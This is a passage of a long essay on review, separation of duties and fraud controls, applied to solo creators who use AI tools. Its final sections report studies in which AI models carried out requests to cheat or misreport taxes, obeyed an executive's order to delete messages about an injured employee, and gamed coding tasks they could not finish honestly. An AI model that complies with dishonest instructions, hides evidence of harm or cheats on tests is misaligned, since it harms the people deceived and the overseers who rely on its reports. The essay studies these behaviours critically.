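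A better test would send some drafts through review and others straight to print, then count the errors in each group, but none of this research did that. Publishers cut review anyway because they could see what it cost. According to The Journalist's Resource, full-time jobs in American newsrooms fell from 56,400 in 2001 to 36,700 in 2014, with particular pressure on copy editors. Poynter (2012) noted that Newsweek replaced its fact-checkers with reporter-researchers in the 1990s. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*, a journalist said she saw copy editing disappear almost in real time while the amount of work stayed the same.

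### Writing for a reader who can refuse

A count of corrections also leaves out the errors that writers avoid because they know someone will check. A reporter who expects the lawyer to ask about "stole" may avoid the word. A review layer is therefore useful even when the reviewer finds nothing.

Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada. One copywriter, who was using ChatGPT to write a promotional case study for a grocery chain, kept thinking of the chain's legal department. "This will not pass our legal," he said, describing the client's point of view. He struggled through prompts and revisions, looked for roundabout ways to say things, and removed language and details that might cause controversy, so the prospect of legal review shaped the text before the lawyers saw it. He is only one interviewee, but he found the experience "super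 difficult", which suggests that anticipating review can be a burden. He may also have removed true and interesting details along with the risky ones.

The New Yorker's checkers also began asking writers for their notes, tapes and transcripts after a court cleared the writer Janet Malcolm in 1994. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued her and the magazine over quotations in a 1983 profile. A writer who knows that a stranger will read her notebook has good reason to keep it legible, though Canby did not say whether notebooks improved. One veteran who disliked the rule handed in a notebook full of scrawls for several stories before she gave in.

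A solo creator who asks a chatbot for the same case study won't think about how a legal department would review it unless she has worked near one. She could ask the chatbot to play the lawyer. A creative director in Clarke and Joffe's study did something similar, asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a 35-year-old marketing executive at the client and then to be the consumer. Unlike her, he still had to face the real client afterwards.

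### What creators accepted from an AI tool

For *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated newsroom for 14 weeks to study how journalists work with AI. Five journalism students used ReelFramer, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, to turn local news articles into short scripts for TikTok. The students chose among the scripts, edited them and acted them out on camera, usually playing all the characters. Each week an editor, who was one of the researchers, reviewed the videos, asked for changes and decided what to publish.

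The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool. The editor published 16, which drew more than 500,000 views. Of the 26 first versions, she found major problems in 12, meaning the student had to reshoot the whole video, and minor problems in 11, meaning the student had to reshoot part of it. The other three could be published as they were.

The editor attributed 11 of the 15 major issues to AI and four to the students. Of the 19 minor issues, she attributed 15 to AI. (The paper's breakdown by video adds up to slightly more issues, but in almost the same proportion.) Here are the major ones:

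| Problem with the video | From AI | From the students |
|---|---|---|
| Upbeat tone, or sounded like an advertisement | 4 | 0 |
| Excessive length or wordiness | 3 | 0 |
| Not enough facts | 2 | 0 |
| Story or format hard to follow | 1 | 1 |
| Sudden opening | 1 | 0 |
| Slow pace | 0 | 2 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |

Few of these issues were falsehoods, so the study doesn't show that AI filled the videos with invented facts. It also doesn't show that AI made the videos worse, because students used the tool for about three-quarters of the videos and the editor attributed about the same share of the issues to it. She also blamed AI for any wrong information in a script it had drafted, even if the student had edited it. One student made three videos without the tool, and the editor found that all three lacked enough information to publish.

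More worryingly, the students had read, edited and spoken the faulty lines themselves. They told viewers "a little bird told me", a strange way to attribute information in a news report, and used the phrase "a comedy of wonders". When the editor asked why, they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists made similar mistakes in a four-week follow-up, in which they produced three videos each. The editor attributed four of their six major issues and five of their eight minor ones to AI. One had said a line about "training my own railings" and, when the editor asked whether this was a local expression, replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

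Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool because acting in short videos was new to them. That would make the problem worse for solo creators, who use AI largely for jobs they have never done. Review did help people learn. Both professionals needed no edits by their third video, and two of the five students eventually needed none. The study had one team and no comparison group without an editor, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

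Models newer than GPT-4 probably write fewer phrases as odd as "training railings", but that may not make the editor's job easier. In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship* (February 2026), Andrew describes the drafts that experts send to her writing team at Google Chrome. The team used to assume that an expert's draft was technically right, however badly written. Now drafts arrive polished but wrong, sometimes because an AI tool changed the meaning while tidying the prose, and sometimes because experts are covering subjects they know less well. Her writers have to check whether the code works and whether the people quoted said those words.

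Sometimes the right decision was not to make a video. One article described what Black History Month meant to a women's club basketball team. With the tool, the creator acts out the characters, and none of the journalists was both Black and female. They decided together that any version they made would displace the voices the story was meant to present, so they dropped the video.

### Every reader present

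In November 2014 the magazine Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student it called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity house. Just over two weeks later the magazine withdrew the account. The police found "no substantive basis" for it as printed, though their chief said this did not mean nothing terrible had happened to her that night.

Coronel, Steve Coll and Kravitz, of Columbia University's journalism school, investigated Rolling Stone's retracted rape story without payment and with the staff's cooperation. Their report in Columbia Journalism Review, *Rolling Stone's investigation*, describes a story handled by a reporter, an editor, a fact-checker, a head of checking, a lawyer and a managing editor. The publisher also read a draft. Coll told the American radio network NPR that the failure involved "basically every level" of the newsroom,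 according to MPR News' *Report on retracted 'Rolling Stone' rape story cites 'systematic failing'* (2015).

PressThink (2015) traces the trouble to the assignment, when the magazine chose its narrative before it had the facts. The reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, told an early contact that she wanted a single, emblematic case. She later found other rape cases at the university in which the authorities had reached a finding, but none was as dramatic as Jackie's.

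Jackie said that three friends had met her that night, and that two of them had worried about what reporting the attack would do to their social lives. Erdely never spoke to any of the three. Her editor, Sean Woods, remembered repeatedly asking whether she could reach them, while she remembered him advising her to put the matter aside. They published the story with false names for the friends. All three told the Columbia team that they would have talked, and their accounts contradicted Jackie's. Erdely also asked the fraternity to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving it the date or other details. Once it had those details, after publication, the fraternity said its records showed no party that night and no member who worked as a lifeguard, as Jackie said her attacker did.

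The fact-checker spent more than four hours on the telephone with Jackie, going over every detail. This was thorough, but it checked the story only against Jackie's own account. The checker also wrongly believed that the university had accepted the story. Erdely had relied on Jackie too, so the failure was shared, as it was with the BBC's Gaza documentary.

The checker noticed that a quotation in the draft, in which one of the friends crudely refused to talk to the magazine, came only from Jackie. "Any way we can confirm with him?" she wrote. She pressed Woods and Erdely, who decided they were comfortable not telling readers that nobody had contacted him. The head of checking had told her staff to come to her when they needed support, but the checker did not go. The head read the final draft herself and raised no concerns. She said later that editors "above my pay grade" had made the decisions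 about the friends. As at the television networks, noticing the problem was not enough because nobody with authority backed the reviewer.

A lawyer also reviewed the draft, but the magazine refused to say what she had asked because lawyer-client communications are confidential. The managing editor, Will Dana, did not know that nobody had confirmed the lifeguard existed. "I had a faith that as it went through the fact-checking," he said, the gaps would be "straightened out". Here the anticipation effect worked backwards, because expecting a later check gave the editor a reason to worry less. A solo creator could make the same mistake by skipping a source because an AI will review the script later.

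One layer of review, the editing, made the article worse. Erdely had noted in her draft that the friends' dialogue came entirely from Jackie, and another draft told readers that Jackie refused to give the lifeguard's full name. Woods cut that disclosure, considered restoring it and decided not to.

The Columbia team blamed Rolling Stone's method rather than a lack of resources, although the magazine's full-time editorial staff had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008. It recommended firmer rules on using pseudonyms, checking damaging claims and giving people the details of what the magazine planned to print about them. Rolling Stone's senior editors saw no need to change their system. Kristen Lombardi, who had reported on campus rape for the Center for Public Integrity, already worked the way the team recommended. She told women at the start that she would have to seek documents and talk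 to the accused, and was prepared to walk away if they were not ready for that.

On 3 November, sixteen days before the story came out, the magazine agreed to stop trying to find the lifeguard so that Jackie would keep cooperating. About a week after publication, Erdely asked Jackie again for his name. Jackie gave one but was unsure how to spell the surname, and Erdely began to doubt the story, which six other people at the magazine had read or checked.

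## What internal-control theory says about one person holding every role

Rolling Stone's story had plenty of reviewers and still failed, so counting reviewers is a poor way to judge a review system. Accountants have a better way, developed mainly to protect money. They call the whole set of safeguards internal control.

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) is one of the most widely used descriptions of internal control. COSO is a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing bodies. The framework defines internal control as a process, carried out by an organisation's board, managers and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance" of meeting objectives in operations, reporting and compliance with the law. The assurance is not absolute because people misjudge things, make mistakes, override controls or collude to get round them. The framework covers organisations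 of every size, and COSO accepts that small ones can have effective controls with less formality. It is less useful to an organisation of one, since most of it depends on someone other than the person doing the work looking at the results.

### How separate duties protect a payment

St Odo's, the invented food bank that paid its treasurer £7,000 without any paperwork, now wants to buy a freezer for the same sum. The kitchen manager asks for the freezer, the trustees approve the price and the supplier, the treasurer sends the money, and a bookkeeper enters the payment in the accounts. At the end of the month, a trustee who did none of these things compares the accounts with the bank statement. A treasurer who wanted to steal £7,000 with a false invoice would have to deceive the trustees, and could still be caught if the trustee checking the bank statement asked to see the freezer.

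If the treasurer holds all five jobs, she can invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it, record the payment as kitchen equipment and check it against the bank statement. The records will agree because she wrote all of them except the bank statement, which only she reads.

An honest treasurer needs separation of duties almost as much. If Mrs Quill really lent the food bank the money, two trustees' signatures on the loan would have quickly cleared her.

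The Open University's *Corporate fraud and criminal behaviour* lists segregation of duties, proper authorisation, adequate records, physical control of assets and independent checks as internal controls. Someone working alone can keep good records and lock up her files, but she can't separate duties or check her own work independently. She can authorise her own work, but only as a formality.

Fraud at small firms shows the risk of letting one person control payments. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that more than a quarter of small-business frauds in a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) involved cheque tampering, which commonly occurs where the duties for paying out cash are not separated. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), cheque and payment tampering appears in 18% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 8% at larger ones.

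### The same duties in publishing

Publishing a work involves proposing it, making it, approving it for release and checking it. Channel 4 divides these duties among an independent company, a commissioning editor and a lawyer, though the commissioning editor both orders and approves programmes.

A solo creator still holds all four duties when AI does much of the making, because no duty passes to another person. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises organisations to treat the software's output as claims that need evidence, and to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve what it produces. A solo creator both writes the prompt and decides whether the answer is acceptable. If she asks an AI reviewer for a second opinion, she writes that prompt as well.

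The comparison with payments is limited because published work doesn't always have an equivalent of the bank statement. The bank keeps its own record, which the treasurer can't alter, so anyone who reads it can find out where the money went. Some published claims can be checked against a similar record, such as the laboratory's report on the lake water or a recording of an interview. No such record exists for a sentence that is accurate but unfair, or for generated footage of brown water.

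The trustees' approval of the freezer is a preventive control, because it comes before the money leaves. The monthly comparison with the bank statement is a detective control, which finds a problem afterwards. The latest revision of *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, emphasises putting preventive controls first. One reason may be that fraud victims often don't get their money back. In the cases that ACFE collected, 56% of victims recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything.

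Publishers have even more reason to prefer preventive controls, such as review before release, to detective ones, such as corrections, complaints and lawsuits. A correction seldom reaches everyone who saw the mistake, if it appears at all. Detective controls are easier for a solo creator to arrange, though, because an outsider can review a video a month later without delaying its release.

### Mistakes, lies and the owner's privilege

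A reviewer needs information the maker lacked, or at least a fresh eye, to catch an honest mistake. To catch a lie, she must also have no share in the profit from it, and she has to work harder because liars prepare for review. Of ACFE's cases, 39% involved forged paper documents and only 11% involved no concealment. Such preparation helps explain how Claas Relotius got his fabrications past Der Spiegel's checkers.

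ACFE's figures are good evidence of how large, detected frauds happen, but they can't show how common fraud is. In 2025 ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case of fraud by someone inside an organisation that they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, covering 143 countries and territories. The survey therefore leaves out every undiscovered fraud and most small ones, and it has no comparison group of organisations without a fraud.

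The examiners named override, which is when somebody with authority sets a control aside, as the main weakness in 19% of cases, behind a lack of controls (33%) and just ahead of a lack of management review (18%). International auditing standards require auditors to treat override as a risk at every company, however good its controls look.

Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but their schemes caused a median loss of $475,000 and ran for a median of 23 months. For ordinary employees, the figures were $50,000 and eight months. Owners have access to more money, which must explain part of the gap. Organisations also imposed no punishment on owners and executives in 12% of cases, against 2% for employees and managers.

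A solo creator hardly needs to override controls, because she can reject an AI reviewer's objection by closing a window. Unless she saves the exchange, nobody else will know the objection was made. At Der Spiegel, by contrast, checkers leave a record when an author rejects a correction.

On the other hand, she lacks some of an employee's temptations. ACFE counts only frauds against the fraudster's own organisation, and she can't defraud herself. She also pays if somebody sues, whereas an employer would usually pay for a staff writer. That should make her more careful about the dangers she knows of, but it doesn't protect her from mistakes she never notices. It also does little for viewers when she gains at their expense, for example by hiding that a sponsor paid for a favourable review.

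Sponsors make collusion possible, meaning that two or more people cooperate to defeat the separation of duties between them. Of ACFE's cases, 49% involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for someone acting alone, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE thinks this is partly because groups can get around controls, though a large fraud may also need more people. On the quiz shows, the producers and the coached contestants colluded while the network's reviewers read the scripts. A solo creator has the small advantage of having no colleagues to collude with, but can still collude with outsiders. Frauds that involved a customer had a median loss of $372,000, compared with $200,000 for those that involved another employee.

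### What three reviewers miss

If three reviewers check 1,000 faulty items in turn and each misses 30% of those that reach them, the first lets through 300, the second 90 and the third 27.

That multiplication works only if the reviewers are independent, meaning that an item which got past one of them is no harder than any other for the next. Suppose instead that a fifth of each reviewer's misses are shared failures, which all three make together. A fifth of 300 is 60, so 60 items get through however hard anyone tries. Each reviewer also misses another 24% on her own account, and 0.24 cubed is about 0.014, which adds 14 more. The total is 74, nearly three times the 27 that independent reviewers would let through. (This is the usual shortcut. If each reviewer's other misses can fall only on the remaining 940 items, the total is 76.)

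| Number of reviewers | Faults let through if all misses are independent | Faults let through if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 118 |
| 3 | 27 | 74 |
| 4 | 8 | 63 |

Reducing the overlap helps more than adding reviewers. If only a tenth of the misses were shared, three reviewers would let through about 50 faults, fewer than the 63 that four reviewers let through when a fifth are shared. An organisation with three journalists reading a script would therefore probably do better to replace one of them with a lawyer, or someone who lives beside the lake, than to add a fourth journalist. The same applies to a solo creator who has several AI models check a script, if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

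The 30% miss rate is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that reviewers add no new faults, that people work as hard with colleagues as without them, and that every fault found is fixed, which was not true at Rolling Stone. If whoever decides ignores a fifth of all objections, each layer in effect misses 44% of the faults, and three independent layers let through 85 of every 1,000 faults instead of 27.

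A solo creator may ignore more than a fifth of reviewers' findings, because nobody can make her act on them. If she ignores half, 65% of faults get past each layer, and three layers let through 275 of every 1,000. A single reviewer whose findings she always acted on would let through only slightly more.

### What happens when nurses check twice

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. These checks are a good test of the arithmetic because a dose is either right or wrong. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent.

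Most of the rest were "primed", meaning something the first nurse said or did told the second what to expect. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. If a second reviewer only confirms what the first one said, all 300 faults remain. The review recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and compare it with the prepared dose before learning anything about the first nurse's check. The BBC's staff relied on Hoyo Films instead of checking independently.

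Nurses had understandable reasons for checking together. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Two registered nurses had to sign, but the wards were short of staff and time, and the nurses often knew both the medicine and the patient. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct nearly every time, which makes the habit hard to break.

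*Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation in which hospital staff had to give a patient an opioid safely in a setting that contained deliberate errors. Only 55% noticed an allergy in the patient's records, 55% a drug of the wrong strength or form, 60% a mismatch between the names on the wristband and in the records, and 63% an expired drug. Between 37% and 45% of staff missed each of these errors, so a miss rate of 30% for one careful person is not especially pessimistic. Staff also completed a median of only one of the seven items on the double-check. They did much better on the routine parts of the job, and 95% drew up the correct volume.

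It is harder to say whether double-checking reduces errors in practice. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%. Nurses in the study double-checked 260 prescriptions, and 11 of those still had omitted doses. The paper also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers did better than one, largely because most of the comparisons had not established whether the second check was independent.

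Survey results on double-checking are mixed. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked only the most dangerous drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double-check were not significantly worse than units that checked everything, which is hard to explain if checking caused the difference. The units reported their own errors, and those that look hardest for errors may find more of them.

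In *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals, anaesthetists who did not always double-check their drugs had about three and a half times the risk of an error. This too is weak evidence, because people who skip checks may be careless in other ways. The survey also found more errors when anaesthetists used drugs a colleague had prepared, and it recommends that they prepare their own. That advice conflicts with segregation of duties. Splitting a job between people creates handovers, and a handover can introduce a mistake, as the editing did at Rolling Stone. A solo creator has fewer handovers to people, but she makes one each time she gives a chatbot a document and gets back a summary.

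### When a second person makes things worse

Many organisations try to prevent corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision, because bribing two people is thought to be harder than bribing one. Economists test it with a bribery game, in which one player can pay another, who acts as an official, to make a choice that benefits the briber at the expense of other participants. In the original version, the chance of discovery was 0.3%, and discovery led to exclusion from the experiment.

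Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) found more corruption when two people had to decide together than when one decided alone. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* describes three such experiments, two of which found that the principle increased corruption and one that it reduced it. The one that found a reduction, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference when the players met once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

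A partner can evidently supply an excuse for cheating as easily as an objection to it. In other laboratory games, pairs cheated less when the partners' profits diverged, which fits the quiz shows, where everyone profited together. The players had no job or reputation to lose, so the results don't show that four-eyes rules fail in companies. The games also tested temptation shared by two people, which differs from one person refusing a dishonest instruction. But the results do suggest that a solo creator would get little protection from a business partner who takes half of the advertising money.

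Extra reviewers can also change how everybody else behaves. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this might make the sites less secure. More guards could bring more common-mode errors, in which one fault defeats several protections at once, for example if a new guard is working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are watching may also make less effort, which Sagan called social shirking. An organisation that feels well protected may start taking bigger risks, which he called overcompensation. Rolling Stone's managing editor had done something similar because of his faith in fact-checking.

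In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and kept adding guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism would do harm under the modeller's assumptions, but not how much real guards slack off.

Three independent reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer only if laziness raises the share of faults each of them misses from 30% to more than about 67%. For overcompensation to cancel out the benefit of three reviewers, the makers would have to produce about four times as many faulty items, assuming a fifth of misses are shared. Smaller changes of both kinds could add up, and the hospital evidence suggests that second checks can become nearly worthless. Still, extra layers seem more likely to fall short than to do harm. Nuclear security is different because a single treacherous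 guard could cause a catastrophe, while a bad fact-checker usually just fails to help.

### What a firm too small to separate duties can do

COSO tells managers to separate incompatible duties, and to choose alternative controls where this isn't practical. Small firms have to rely on these compensating controls, but many don't have them. In ACFE's cases, 41% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had management review at the time of the fraud, against 79% of larger ones. For surprise audits the figures were 16% and 52%. The small organisations had the highest median loss, $126,000, and a loss of that size hurts a small firm far more than a large one. The figure was only slightly higher than the largest organisations' $123,000, perhaps because a small firm has less to steal.

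Auditors usually start with the bank reconciliation. Someone who doesn't make the payments, often the owner or an outside accountant, gets the statement directly from the bank and compares it with the books. A solo creator can do something similar by tracing each factual claim to a document that neither she nor her software produced. That means reading the laboratory's own report, because a chatbot's summary of it is like a treasurer's summary of the bank statement. This would have caught the line about sewage making the girl ill, provided she was willing to see the difference. The check is weaker than the accountant's because she is still reviewing her own work.

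Logs cost almost nothing. COSO's guidance on generative AI suggests keeping prompts, outputs, and the model's version and settings when the stakes are high, in enough detail to show who approved what and when. A solo creator could save these in a folder with her sources, licences and signed releases, and add each objection from an AI reviewer with her reason for rejecting it. A log prevents nothing by itself. It also depends on her honesty, because she can delete whatever embarrasses her, whereas the treasurer can't delete the bank's records. It is most useful when somebody else asks to see it, or when she has to prove that she acted in good faith, which Mrs Quill could not do.

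An accountant can sample payments after they are made, picking some at random and asking for the evidence behind each. In ACFE's survey, organisations that had surprise audits discovered frauds after a median of eight months, compared with 16 months at those without, and lost half as much. Well-run organisations may simply be more likely to hold surprise audits and to limit fraud, but the threat of an unannounced check probably deters some people too.

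A solo creator could pay a freelance fact-checker to examine ten of her last hundred videos, as long as the fact-checker chooses them. If ten of the hundred contained a serious fault and the checker missed 30% of the faults he looked at, he would have about an even chance of finding at least one. That is poor protection for the public, who have already seen the videos. She could still learn from the review that she habitually overstates medical claims or forgets to ask the other side.

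Tips exposed 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, whom a solo creator doesn't have, but 21% came from customers. The closest she has to customers are her viewers and the people she makes videos about. A published address for complaints and a visible list of corrections would help them reach her, though few people who find errors in newspapers report them.

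An outside review before release comes closest to real segregation of duties, because the reviewer sees the work while there is still time to change it. The review needn't cover everything. A lawyer could review only the scripts that accuse a named person or company, much as the American networks kept reviewing their riskiest programmes after the cuts. Two solo creators could also review each other's scripts for free, though each would have a reason to go easy on the other, and they may well share blind spots.

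She hires any reviewer herself and can publish over his objections. She could give up part of that power by agreeing with a sponsor that it will pay for a video only after the reviewer approves it. NBC had the same leverage over the producers of *Quantum Leap*.

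## Colleagues who refuse and machines that comply

Unlike a hired reviewer, a camera operator can stop a shoot by refusing to film. Nobody designed this power as a control, and he usually has no reason to use it, but it matters when somebody asks him to help with a lie.

Suppose the producer of the lake video had found no sick swimmer and decided to invent one. He would have to ask the researcher to find a woman willing to pose as a sick girl's mother, coach her, and get a crew to film her. Each of them would have to understand the plan, at least roughly, and accept it. The producer would have to say it aloud, which is unpleasant, and any of them could refuse or resign. Someone who refused would still know about the plan and could tell the channel or the water company, so replacing the researcher would add another person who could expose the producer.

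A solo creator can type "tired mother in a kitchen describes her daughter's stomach illness" and get the clip in minutes. The prompt itself isn't deceptive, since the same clip could be used in a drama. The deception happens when the creator publishes the clip as a real interview, and she never has to tell anyone that she plans to.

### What people ask a machine to do

Many people turn down a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Researchers call this the moral cost of lying. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether handing work to a machine lowers that cost. They ran 13 experiments in four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title.

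Participants in the first two studies saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so an honest person made 35 cents and a thorough liar made 60. Study 1 divided 597 people at random into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which each group instructed in a different way. In Study 2, with 801 people, using the program was optional, and about half of those who had the choice used it. The two studies gave almost the same results:

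| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A person who writes rules for the program has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a one. With a dial, the person only has to favour profit and can leave the method of cheating to the program.

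The dial results make the cheating look worse than it was, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest and moving the dial even one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. Still, between a third and a half of participants cheated fully.

A solo creator who asks for "the most persuasive version" of a script is using something like the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention that US regulators took action against a review-writing tool because it turned users' vague prompts into specific false claims. But people can set vague goals for each other too, as Revlon's executives did with the quiz producers. The experiments offered the dial only to people instructing machines, so the results can't show that the same people would have been more honest with a human assistant.

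### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Study 3 compared human and machine assistants. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, one for a person and one for a chatbot, on how to report the die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Another 975 people carried out the instructions without knowing whether the writer had meant them for a person or a machine. They earned a bonus for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4.

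Some writers were blunt, including one who asked the assistant to "please cheat for the maximum". People carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 carried out 93%.

Study 4 used a tax return instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The researchers analysed instructions from 695 participants and had 869 others carry them out. When the person giving instructions wanted to declare nothing, human assistants complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. The gaps were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

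In the tax game, people and machines declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases, so outright refusal does not explain the gap. The gap came from the 39% of people who declared part of the income, which the machines hardly ever did. These human assistants told a smaller lie than the one they had been asked to tell. A researcher who dislikes an instruction may do much the same at work by quietly finding a milder quotation than the producer wanted.

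Köbis and colleagues then tested three guardrail messages meant to stop the machines from cheating: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban ("You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message.

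With no guardrail, Llama carried out 79% of the requests to cheat fully at dice, and the other three models carried out 98%. Any of the six guardrails made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. That ban also worked best in the tax game, where the specific reminder in the system prompt made no significant difference.

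The person who wants to cheat writes the user's message and can leave out the ban. A company could add the ban automatically, as the researchers did, but it would need a separate ban for each kind of lie. A solo creator who distrusts herself could write her own, such as "never invent a quotation", but she could also delete it.

In these small, anonymous games, the assistants would never meet the person instructing them, and nobody risked a job by refusing. A real employee should be less likely to refuse because they have more to lose, but more likely if they know the person the lie would hurt. The assistants didn't work in teams, so the games can't show whether colleagues would have made one another more or less likely to refuse.

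People also asked machines for little or no more cheating than they asked of other people. The researchers found no clear difference in the dice task. In the tax game, the people writing instructions wanted machines to declare 83% of income and other people to declare 85%. So when people give instructions in plain language, the danger comes mostly from the assistant's compliance.

### What newer models refuse

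The four models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the dice game with 2026 models, but other tests suggest the best ones now refuse much more often.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. An employee discovers fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then sends a message that he is stuck in the basement, bleeding. The chief executive orders the model to delete the man's messages. Twelve of the models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and the other four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages every time, while the newer GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help for the man. Rivasseau acknowledges that the models that refused may have recognised the scenario as a test.

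Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four models that never obeyed in the basement case, yet it had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully at dice. The most likely explanation is that the basement case was more serious. When Rivasseau made the evidence of harm subtler, for example by leaving out the word "bleeding", Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes obeyed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, found a similar pattern, with models declining 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Most dishonesty in a solo creator's work, such as an inflated health claim, is more like cheating at dice than like the basement case.

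Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models in small teams. A scripted teammate pushed the model to take a dangerous shortcut, or falsified a result and asked the model to go along. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of these tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted the dangerous requests 75% of the time.

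That is a large improvement on the dice game, though the requests were also more dangerous. But to pass the test on falsified results, a model had to tell the person accountable for the work. A solo creator is that person, so if she falsifies the results herself, telling her alerts nobody else.

A test on commercial images comes closer to a solo creator's work. Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, asked 176 people and 11 models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, and only the information attached to each file showed which. Some participants got a plain request, some got a reminder to respect copyright, and others got a hurried request that told them not to worry about licences. Here is how often they chose a copyrighted picture, across the three tasks:

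| Instruction | People | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

People were the best at obeying the law when told to. When told to ignore it, they obeyed it less than the closed models, which only their makers can run. Hui and colleagues think the mere mention of licences may have made those models more careful. Each figure for people is based on only about fifteen participants, so the exact percentages mean little. But the result weakens any claim that a human assistant will reliably object where a machine won't, at least when the violation is using a picture library's images without a licence.

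Some models also cheat without being told to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, never chose the dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 attempts at coding tasks it could not complete honestly. A solo creator therefore can't tell how her assistant will behave by asking it about its principles. Two Claude models given the same coding tasks never cheated, and they pointed out the problem almost every time. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on coding tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated in 95% of attempts, and its successor Gemini 4 Argon, released 16 months later, cheated in 13%.

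### Groups that lie more than their members

Colleagues can also make each other less honest. *I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016) compared how the same people behaved alone and in groups, with 273 participants according to its publisher, INFORMS. They lied much more in groups, mainly because they could talk to each other first. The increase was as large when the others gained nothing from a member's lie. This is evidence against the idea that colleagues with no stake in the profits will keep each other honest.

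Schudy explains in *Do People Tend to Behave Dishonestly in Groups?* that group members exchange arguments for and against lying and become more pessimistic about other people's honesty. People who believe that everyone exaggerates will find it easier to exaggerate themselves.

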